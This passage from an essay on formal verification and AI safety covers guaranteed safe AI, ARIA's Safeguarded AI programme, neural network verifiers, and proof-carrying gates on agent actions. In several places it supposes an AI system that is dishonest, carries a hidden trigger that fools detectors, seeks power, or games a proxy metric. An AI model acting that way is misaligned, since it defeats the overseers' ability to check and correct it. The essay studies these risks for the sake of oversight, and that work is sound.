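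Showing that an assumption has failed is much easier than showing that it holds. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, points out that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Attacks that are too slow to run are harder to check. In about a week, Claude also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. According to Anthropic, two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

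On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's standards for protection against quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are or work out which security proofs rely on an assumption that no longer holds.

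The companies did support the US government's call for a faster move to the newer standards, and they plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Those standards use different mathematics, but their security also depends on problems that people believe are hard but have not proved to be. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a system should come from how well it withstands scrutiny, and that designers should leave enough margin for attacks to improve. Both suggestions are sensible, but scrutiny by today's models cannot show what a much more capable model will find.

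### What to ask for besides the proof

An overseer should ask for a list of everything the proof assumes about the world outside it. Lean's `#print axioms` doesn't produce this list, because an assumption such as "the runtime allocates memory correctly" isn't a logical axiom. The developers have to write it themselves, and someone who didn't work on the project should look for omissions.

An assumption that can be stated formally should appear in the theorem as a condition, such as "if factoring is hard, these messages stay private". Declaring it as an axiom would be riskier, because a later proof that factoring is easy would contradict the axiom, and Lean could then prove anything. If the assumption is a condition, that proof would make only the theorems with that condition useless.

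Each assumption also needs evidence, and somebody has to watch for signs that it has failed. For an organisation that wants to use lean-zip to open files from strangers, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Evidence to ask for | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates the Lean code correctly | A comparison with zlib on millions of files | The two programs give different output |
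| The runtime allocates memory correctly | Fuzzing and a review of the C++ code | A crash, or a security notice for Lean |
| The archive reader rejects malformed files | A theorem about it, or tests with malicious files | A small file uses a huge amount of memory |
| The processor behaves as its manual describes | The maker's list of known faults | A newly published fault or attack |
| Nobody can forge the signature on an update | Years of public attempts to break the method | A better attack, or official advice to switch |

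Fonseca's results suggest spending most of the testing effort on the connecting code and the boundary around it. The overseer should also repeat the tests with the strongest system they can get, because a year of fuzzing with an older model is a weak reason to trust a runtime once much better models are available.

Dykstra recommends recording which claims depend on which assumptions, so that people can withdraw those claims when an assumption fails. He also proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which is roughly how long the withdrawal takes. If a chip maker announces a fault on Monday and an organisation is still relying on the affected proofs on Friday, the delay is at least four days. An overseer can practise by announcing an imaginary fault and timing the response.

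Monitoring can miss a broken assumption, because an adversary who finds one has every reason to keep it secret. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found existed all along, and nobody outside could have detected them by watching for published attacks. So the overseer also needs to limit the damage from failures that nobody has noticed. For lean-zip, that could mean running it in a sandbox with fixed memory and no network access, and making the signature method easy to replace.

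## Which claims about the physical world and people can be formalized

The theorem about lean-zip depends on assumptions about a computer, which people designed and can take apart. A theorem about a warehouse robot also depends on assumptions about its brakes, the floor and anyone who walks in front of it.

### A robot that has to stop

Suppose a robot is moving at speed v when its sensor detects an obstacle. The brakes take t seconds to engage, and the robot travels vt in that time. It then slows down at a constant rate a. After s seconds of braking it has gone a further vs − as²/2, and this can never exceed v²/2a. The difference between the two is (v − as)²/2a, a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative. Lean accepts a short proof:

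```
theorem braking (v a s : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) :
    v*s - a*s^2/2 ≤ v^2/(2*a) := by
  rw [le_div_iff₀ (by positivity)]
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (v - a*s)]
```

The robot therefore stops within vt + v²/2a. At 2 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. If a wet floor reduces the deceleration to 2 m/s², the distance rises to 1.2 metres. The theorem holds for any positive `a`, so only a measurement can show which deceleration applies. A robot that leaves 1 metre of clearance would stop in time at 4 m/s² but could hit someone at 2 m/s².

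An overseer who wants to rely on a proof about the physical world needs to ask three questions:

1. Can people define the terms? Distance, speed and time have exact definitions, so "stops within 1.2 metres" does too.
2. Is there a world model accurate enough for the purpose? Real brakes don't slow a robot at a constant rate, but the formula still gives a safe distance if a is the lowest deceleration the robot ever has while braking.
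3. Can somebody check the assumptions while the system is in use? The robot can measure how quickly it slows each time it brakes. If oil on the floor cuts the deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot can limit its speed to 1.4 m/s and still stop within 1.2 metres. This helps only if the robot discovers the oil before it has to stop for someone.

Nobody has a good model of human behaviour, which can make it hard to prove claims about a robot that works among people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a model that allows a range of human behaviour without predicting which behaviour will occur. The proof then has to cover everything in that range.

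Suppose we model people as walking in any direction at up to 1.5 m/s. The robot takes 1.1 seconds to stop on the wet floor, and in that time a person can come 1.65 metres closer. If the robot brakes whenever somebody is within 2.85 metres, it will stop before they touch, whatever the person intends. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who runs. Allowing for a sprint at 8 m/s raises the braking distance to 10 metres, so the robot would hardly move in a busy warehouse.

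Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a result proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that makes ten decisions a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a modelling error each time, the guarantee falls to about 75% over an eight-hour shift, even if the proof is correct.

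### Four claims, from easier to harder

All three questions have good answers for aircraft controllers. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when two aircraft get too close. "Too close" is a distance, and engineers have tested the equations of flight for a century. The proof assumed that aircraft follow the instructions and have no mechanical faults. Instruments can show whether an aircraft is climbing as instructed. The proof still covered only part of the problem, and many of the difficulties it uncovered had to be explored in simulation.

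A company that makes DNA to order has to decide which orders to accept. It could ask for a proof that a sequence is on an approved list, which is an exact claim that a program can check. It could also ask for a proof that nobody can use the sequence to cause harm, but that would require a world model that predicts everything a new sequence might do in a human body, and nobody can predict that. Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA screening among their examples and describe the necessary world model as "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology", which covers a large part of medicine.

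The narrower claim is still useful, but it depends on the people who maintain the list. If the list only names known dangerous sequences, new dangerous ones get through. Allowing only approved sequences would block those, but it would also block harmless new research that nobody has reviewed yet.

People can define a safety requirement for a drug, such as "fewer than one patient in 1,000 suffers liver failure", but they have no model that predicts whether the drug meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of physics would not be enough, since toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws. So companies run trials, and mathematics can help to interpret them. If the true rate were one in 1,000 or higher, the chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 randomly chosen patients would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A proof assistant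 can check that calculation, but not whether the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug, so doctors have to keep reporting side effects after approval.

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI regulation to resemble drug approval, in which companies "prove" to government experts that a drug meets safety standards. But drug companies supply statistical evidence and regulators accept some risk, so the comparison supports a weaker standard than the one they propose.

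The claim that a plan is good for people is hard to formalize because "good" has no agreed definition. Suppose a new road would shorten the average commute by ten minutes and force 40 families to move. A traffic model might be accurate enough to support a proof about the average commute, given assumptions about how many people will drive. But people disagree about how to weigh those minutes against the families' homes. Many of the consequences will also appear only after the road is built, when it is too late to change the plan.

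A planner could use the average commute as a substitute for "good". Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once somebody optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). For example, an AI system could reduce the average commute by making the longest journeys impossible, forcing the people who made them to give up their jobs, and a proof that the average had fallen would still be correct.

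### The case for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro think people need proofs because a hostile AI system will find any weakness that a proof doesn't rule out. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it, and release it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the computer chips, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones would each need a proof of safety before they could operate. Secure hardware would check each proof, an arrangement they call a "provable contract". Other contracts would control how people change the rules, and the most general of these might encode basic human values.

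Using several checks makes sense because terrorists would have to get past all of them, but some checks are more realistic than others. Engineers could prove that a drone stays inside a permitted area, assuming its position sensor works. Proving that a new biological design is safe for humans would require a world model that drug companies don't have.

Tegmark and Omohundro also give a general argument for relying on proofs, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems. Under the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits the axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

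That conclusion is reasonable for a finite computer if the axioms describe its operation completely, but not for a physical system that the axioms describe only partly. Suppose our only axiom about the robot is that it decelerates at 2 m/s² or more. Nobody can prove that it stops within 1 metre, because a robot that fits the axiom might need 1.2 metres. But the actual robot may always decelerate at 4 m/s² and stop within 0.7 metres. A missing proof is a reason to investigate, and the cause may be a fact that nobody has measured.

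Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Tegmark and Omohundro, offer a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, a safety specification expressed in terms of that model, and a verifier that shows how well the AI system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so it doesn't have to promise that harm is impossible. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

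| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | The top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The impressions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
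| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They don't think the top level of verifier is necessary for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the checker. But they don't claim that anyone can write a specification at the top level.

In the example of a self-driving car, the specification is a set of ranked rules for driving, and the world model includes the road, the weather and other drivers. While the car is moving, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions takes over instead of shutting the car down, which would be dangerous on a motorway. It helps to write the specification for the whole car, because people can define a collision even if they can't define exactly what the camera software should recognise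 as a pedestrian.

Some critics think the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a dangerous AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, accurate enough world models should be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because the overseer's model has to cover every way to fail, which is more than an attacker has to predict to succeed once. The AI system's predictions may also take a form that people can't inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more convincingly that every approach to safety assumes something about the world, and that an explicit model lets people see and debate those assumptions.

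Von Hippel's *Proofs, Not Prayers* describes a more limited agenda, scalable formal oversight. People isolate the AI system and ask it for, say, a calculator app, which they accept only if it comes with a proof that it has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. Formal monitors can also restrict what an AI agent can access. Von Hippel admits that the approach is limited to what people can prove or disprove. It would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, or prevent the wider damage if companies used AI to gamble on house prices, since the harm in both cases depends on what people do next.

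*FormalJudge* (2026) applies similar ideas to the actions of AI agents. A language model translates the user's wishes into a Dafny specification and extracts the relevant facts, and a solver checks by proof whether those facts meet the specification. For example, a shop's agent may not be allowed to refund more than £50 without a manager's approval. If the language model misreads a refund of £450 as £45, the solver will prove that the refund was allowed, and its reasoning will be valid even though the amount is wrong. The extracted facts are the world model here, and the proof assumes they are correct.

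### What happened to ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. Its original aim was to use AI with mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings. The organisers hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

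In November 2025, shortly before applications were due, ARIA ended its search for a team to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes, and made cybersecurity its main application. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that the organisers could no longer assume the riskiest systems would stay out of public reach. A gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can run a similar AI system without one. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that, by May 2026, timely international agreement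 on gatekeepers had also become less likely. Ammann had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann notes that in an earlier US programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Some work on the physical world also continues, and one team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. As the tools improve, Ammann hopes to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices. For models of epidemics or the climate, the goal may have to be proving consistency instead of correctness, which is a much weaker result because a consistent model can still be wrong.

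ARIA's decisions mean that the programme will produce less evidence about physical systems than its founders planned. They don't show that formal models of power grids or supply chains are impossible, since the stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks.

Ammann also considers the choice of specification partly political, because it determines how much risk other people have to accept. ARIA is therefore paying for research into how the people affected could agree on a specification. A proof assistant can show them what follows from each option, but it can't settle disagreements about which to choose.

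### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that plans like these greatly overestimate what formal methods can do outside software. Omohundro replied at length, and others joined the debate.

Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, and the proof covered bugs in the code. Dickson cited an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so by that estimate even a perfect proof would not reduce the other 80%.

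Omohundro replied that people routinely and successfully rely on engineering models. Nobody can prove that a bridge will stand, but engineers have precise rules for designing one. If an AI system designed a bridge, Lean could check a proof that the design follows those rules, so nobody would have to take the system's word for it. Better theory has made bridges safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that later engineering cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

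But another participant objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a bridge to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary. A certificate of compliance therefore protects well against an honest designer's mistakes, but much less well against an AI system that may be dishonest. We can't judge how much less from the record of past bridges.

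In a sharper dispute about biology, Dickson argued that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro pointed out that people can often prove things about a system without simulating it. For example, the energy of a weight on a frictionless spring, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. If k is 2 newtons per metre and the energy is 1 joule, x² can't be more than 1, so the weight stays within 1 metre of the centre however long it bounces. This is a good answer to the claim that every prediction needs a simulation, but it doesn't solve Dickson's problem, because nobody knows of a similar quantity that would show a virus is harmless.

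Omohundro's more practical reply was that a DNA synthesis machine could be restricted to sequences that a responsible body had signed with a cryptographic key, so the machine wouldn't need to assess their biological effects. The theorem would be that the machine makes nothing without a signature. That would be an improvement on machines that anyone can buy and use without these controls, but it gives up the larger promise of 2023, that biochemical designs would be provably safe for humans. Dickson was right about that promise, and a machine restricted to signed sequences is the better thing to build.

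Another participant distinguished proving that a program resists attack from proving that it harms nothing else, which explains much of the disagreement. The first requires a description of the program and of what an attacker can do to it, while the second requires a description of everything the program can affect. For example, a program might send ordinary-looking requests to a database in another country and set off a bug there that nobody knows about. Omohundro said that his aim was mainly to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which is the more manageable task.

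Dickson also doubted that people could collect enough data for a detailed model, even if they knew the right equations. Mapping roughly a millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. How much data a proof needs depends on the claim. The robot's designers needed only the top speed of the people around it, but a proof that a chatbot's answer will mislead nobody would have to account for who reads it and what they already believe. "Mislead" is also hard to define, because, as Dickson noted, a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

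Omohundro held that nobody should expose the public to a system whose risks they can't bound. That rule is reasonable for a DNA machine, but it would rule out every current chatbot. People would therefore have to argue for it as a policy, and adopting it wouldn't make the missing proof any easier to find.

Dickson's doubts are less persuasive when applied to physics itself. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a similar worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro answered that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday conditions, away from black holes and extreme energies. New theories must also agree with old ones wherever experiments have confirmed the old ones. Einstein's corrections to Newton, for example, make no noticeable difference to a braking robot. The practical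 difficulty is that nobody can calculate the grip of a wet floor from particle physics, so engineers have to measure it.

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but he thought only superintelligent systems would help much against the most serious threats, and that they would come too late. Omohundro called timing the biggest challenge and mentioned forecasts that AI would prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. Those forecasts held up well. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof, and that researchers in formal methods and programming languages increasingly formalize their results in Lean or Rocq routinely. Dickson was too pessimistic about secure software. But faster proofs don't provide a model of the human body, and the evidence on that part of his argument hasn't changed much.

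Dickson asked how a buyer could know that their machine is the one described in the proof, since it might have a hidden fault or a deliberate back door. Omohundro proposed tamper-detecting hardware and trustworthy records of where each part came from. Dickson was right that somebody would still have to inspect the machines. Ammann now lists a version of this problem among the programme's open challenges, since a proof is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which system it is about.

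### An AI system that may output only proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, posed a thought experiment in which people build an extremely capable AI system and allow it to output only proofs in set theory, which a machine then checks. If people see only the theorem they asked for and the checker's verdict, the system has very little opportunity to manipulate them. But Yudkowsky doubted that any such theorem would avert a catastrophe.

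Dalrymple and colleagues recommend building something similar for a more modest purpose. Their system would learn only from texts on mathematics and computer science, and it could only work with a theorem prover and add to a library of formal facts. They think this would restrict its potential to seek power. It could then do much of the work of verifying other systems.

A proof can also contain a useful program, if the theorem is that a program meeting some specification exists. A proof-only system could therefore produce a verified firewall, which was Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in 2025. The firewall would protect critical infrastructure such as power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now use the internet. People would still have to extract the program from the proof and run it, and they would then depend on the specification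 and the computer, as with any other verified software.

A better firewall would block some attacks, which may be very valuable. But it would not stop a company from building an AI system that nobody can control, so it doesn't really answer Yudkowsky. A government also couldn't use a proof-only system to find out whether a new virus is dangerous. People can write a biological model in set theory, and the system could prove many theorems about it, but somebody would still have to test in a laboratory whether the model is right.

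## Proving things about an AI system itself

Checking what an AI system produces is a different task from proving how the system will behave, but people often confuse the two because "formal verification" can mean either. The checks on the Riemann proof established that the theorem is true, but not how Claude, which helped write the proof, will answer its next question. An overseer deciding whether to accept a theorem or a program needs a proof about that one product, but releasing the system itself as a chatbot or an agent would require a proof about every output it could give.

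Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Typically, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with 0. Training sets these numbers, which are called the network's parameters.

### How a verifier bounds a network

A verification problem, as Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it, consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. The verifier must find an input that meets the condition and leads to an unsafe output, or show that none exists. The property that researchers study most is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. If a network classifies an image x₀ as a cat, robustness means:

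```
for every image x:
  if |x(i) − x₀(i)| ≤ ε for every pixel i,
  then score(cat, x) > score(k, x) for every other label k
```

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

A tiny network shows how a verifier might prove this. It has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons in each layer. In each layer, one neuron adds its two inputs and the other subtracts the second from the first. We try to prove that the network's first output always exceeds its second when x is within 1 of 10 and y is within 1 of 5.

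The simplest method calculates a range for each neuron. In the first layer, x + y is between 9 + 4 = 13 and 11 + 6 = 17, and x − y is between 9 − 6 = 3 and 11 − 4 = 7. Adding these ranges gives 16 to 24 for the first neuron of the second layer. But that neuron computes (x + y) + (x − y), which is 2x, so its true range is 18 to 22. The calculated range is too wide because it combines values that can't occur together. For example, x + y is 13 only when y is 4, and x − y is 3 only when y is 6.

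| Layer | First neuron, true range | First neuron, calculated | Second neuron, true range | Second neuron, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 to 17 | 13 to 17 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 18 to 22 | 16 to 24 | 8 to 12 | 6 to 14 |
| 3 | 26 to 34 | 22 to 38 | 6 to 14 | 2 to 18 |
| 4 | 36 to 44 | 24 to 56 | 16 to 24 | 4 to 36 |

*Veriphi* (2026) gives the usual test for robustness, which requires the lowest possible score for the right label to exceed the highest possible score for any other. A three-layer network passes because the method calculates these bounds as 22 and 18. A four-layer network fails because the method calculates them as 24 and 36. The right label's score is actually never below 36 and the other label's is never above 24, so the network is robust, but this method can't prove it.

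Better verifiers keep a formula for how each neuron depends on the original inputs. In this example the formulas for the fourth layer are 4x and 4y, which settle the question. Real networks are harder because a neuron's total may be negative for some inputs and positive for others, and no single formula of this kind fits both cases. The verifier then has to use looser bounds or split the problem into smaller ones. The simple method would also work here if we divided each input's range into three, because the test succeeds on all nine of the resulting boxes. But a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and dividing each range into three would produce 3³⁰⁷² boxes. Verifiers therefore have to choose their splits carefully, and they often run out of time.

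### What current tools can prove

The best evidence on current tools comes from the July results of an annual competition, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, a tool that two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, solved 3,108.

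These are high scores, but the networks are small or the properties are narrow:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label |
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules across ranges of positions and speeds |
| Image classifiers with a transformer design | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
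| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Changing selected pixels, from one to all of them, doesn't change the label |

The aircraft networks have only five inputs, so a proof can cover large ranges of situations. For images, each proof covers small changes to one picture. The transformers are the most similar to today's language models, but their designers limited them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. They label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16.

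Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but even then many of its answers remain unproved. One such image classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer both correct and robust for 66%. Another network, which had to withstand changes four times as large, labels 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and robust for 35%.

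The overseer also has to trust the verifier. Eight of the competition's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, and even the winner did so once. A proof assistant's kernel could catch false claims of robustness if the tools wrote out their proofs. The competition doesn't yet require this, though its organisers call it a long-term goal. Many tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks round their calculations, so a result very close to the boundary can change when the network runs.

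*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies related methods to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The paper tries to prove that the main target of an attention head, a part of the model that controls how much each word draws on the others, stays the same when the numbers representing the words change slightly. By the paper's calibration, these changes reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't cover any other actual sentence. The method took about 45 minutes per example on a version with 355 million parameters. For the deeper layers, the results also depend on a sampled estimate of one error term, so they are not complete proofs.

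### Why "never causes harm" has no formula

Even with much faster verifiers, people would still need to specify a property to prove. Robustness is easy to state because it only compares a network's answers with one another. The answers don't have to be right, so a network that labels every image a cat is perfectly robust. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, complains that many papers in this field substantially over-claim. An easy way to over-claim is to call a network "verified" without naming the property that was proved.

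A formula for "never causes harm" would have to classify every possible output as harmful or harmless. But the advice "take two tablets every four hours" may help one reader and poison another, so the formula would need a model of the world that includes the reader.

Narrow rules about text, such as "The reply never contains this card number", can be written as formulas, and verifiers for language models can look for replies that break them. But a model could satisfy that rule and still reveal the number by spelling out the digits as words.

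The sentence classifier in the competition shows how a formula can fail to capture much of what its designers intended. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each rewording into a point given by 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a rewording that nobody generated may lie outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

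*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to put an upper limit on how often a model produces rare unsafe outputs. This is more realistic than ruling them out completely, but people still have to define "unsafe" and specify which inputs the model is likely to receive.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

If people understand how a network works, they may be able to prove things about it without checking every case. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. There are about 17 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and shows that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average.

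The group then worked out how the networks do it. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that gets the most attention. Using part of this explanation, the group proved a lower bound on accuracy by examining only inputs with at most three different numbers. That proof needed about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy. A shorter proof, with about 2 million operations, guaranteed only 70.2%.

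The networks were just as accurate as before, but the shorter proofs lost information. Each network contains small effects that nobody can explain, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. This is the same problem as letting y be 4 and 6 at once. Gross and colleagues identify the build-up of these errors as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

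Later work has made limited progress. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that a more complete explanation of another kind of small network gave tighter bounds. People had to write all these proofs by hand, so *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explored generating them from a crosscoder, a tool that automatically breaks a network's activity into simpler features. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the resulting bounds were informative for some individual layers but useless for the whole model.

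Hadad and colleagues instead use verifiers to test explanations. Researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for some behaviour. The group joins the circuit and the full network side by side into one larger network, then uses a verifier to try to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a region. In their tests on image classifiers, circuits found by ordinary sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. The method is a good way to catch a wrong explanation, but it only works on networks small enough for the verifiers to handle.

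### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, supported the work on compact proofs but concluded from it that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. The reason it gives in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is that a proof must bound every interaction between the parts of a network, including the irrelevant ones.

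The center's alternative is to assume that there is no hidden pattern until somebody points one out. Mathematicians already reason this way about the digits of π. They haven't proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but they expect it because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common than another. Such a heuristic argument gives a best estimate, which people revise if they discover a pattern. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the center's heuristic estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

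The center hopes to use such arguments to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all three hold is one in 10¹⁸. Finding such a case by testing random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ tries, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about 3 million.

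But if the system contains a hidden trigger that makes all three conditions hold together, the true probability could be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. A proof can't fail this way, because it would have to establish that the conditions are independent. A kernel can't check that a search for hidden patterns was thorough, so an overseer who accepts a heuristic argument is relying on somebody having searched well enough, which is difficult if the system is more capable than the people searching.

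Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it outputs. A trigger hidden this way would be invisible in a finished network. As a partial answer, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of the center's researchers, proposes recording patterns as training creates them. According to the essay, the researchers don't fully understand even one non-trivial example of using such patterns to improve estimates, have done little work on realistic inputs, and have no mathematical definition of good behaviour. A detector could stand in for that definition, but a sufficiently capable system might fool it.

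The most concrete result so far is for networks with random parameters. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its parameters, without running any inputs through it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this was sometimes over 100 times as efficient as averaging over sampled inputs. The networks were untrained, so they had none of the learned patterns that make real systems useful and potentially dangerous.

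### Deploying code instead of the network

Tegmark suggests avoiding the problem by not deploying the most powerful networks. People would instead use a network to discover knowledge and algorithms, have it write these as a program with a proof, and run the program. In his example, if a scientist worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls.

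The networks that pick the largest of four numbers are an ideal case because anyone who understands what they learned can replace them with a one-line program that compares the numbers. The program is right every time, an improvement on the networks' 99.92% accuracy. Its correctness is trivial to prove, so nobody needs to prove anything about the original networks.

Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can extract in this way. If so, the method would become more useful as AI systems become harder to understand. He argues partly by analogy, noting that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. He also cites AI systems' rising success rates at writing verified code, which have climbed much further since his talk in November 2025.

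This evidence is weak. The success rates show that AI systems are getting better at meeting specifications that people give them, but they don't measure what share of a network's own knowledge ends up in the code. A direct test would take tasks that a network does well, ask it for a verified program for each, and measure how much worse the programs perform than the network. Repeating this with more capable networks would show whether the gap shrinks. The test would also need a rule against copying, since a neural network is itself a program and could return its own parameters, and people have to be able to prove the properties they care about in the extracted code.

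Open-ended conversation is probably the hardest task to move from a neural network to a verified program. A good reply to someone whose father has just died depends on what they said, how they said it and what they may want to hear, and nobody can write a specification that separates good replies from bad ones. The knowledge behind the reply may also consist of countless small associations rather than a short algorithm. Recognising a face or translating a joke presents similar problems. A chatbot could use verified programs for arithmetic and database searches, but a neural network would still generate its replies. Tegmark's group is instead verifying the messaging app Signal, which is a sensible choice because people can state many of an app's security requirements exactly.

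### Actions that carry proofs

An intermediate design keeps the network in use but applies proof-carrying code to each of its actions. The network can act only through a gate. It proposes an action along with a proof that the action obeys fixed rules, and the gate carries out the action only if the proof passes.

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's computer network, and no outside computer is allowed to reach the payroll database. Before the agent can open a new connection for a supplier, it must prove that the change will leave no route from outside to the database. The overseer doesn't need a proof about the agent itself, which could have any number of parameters and any motives.

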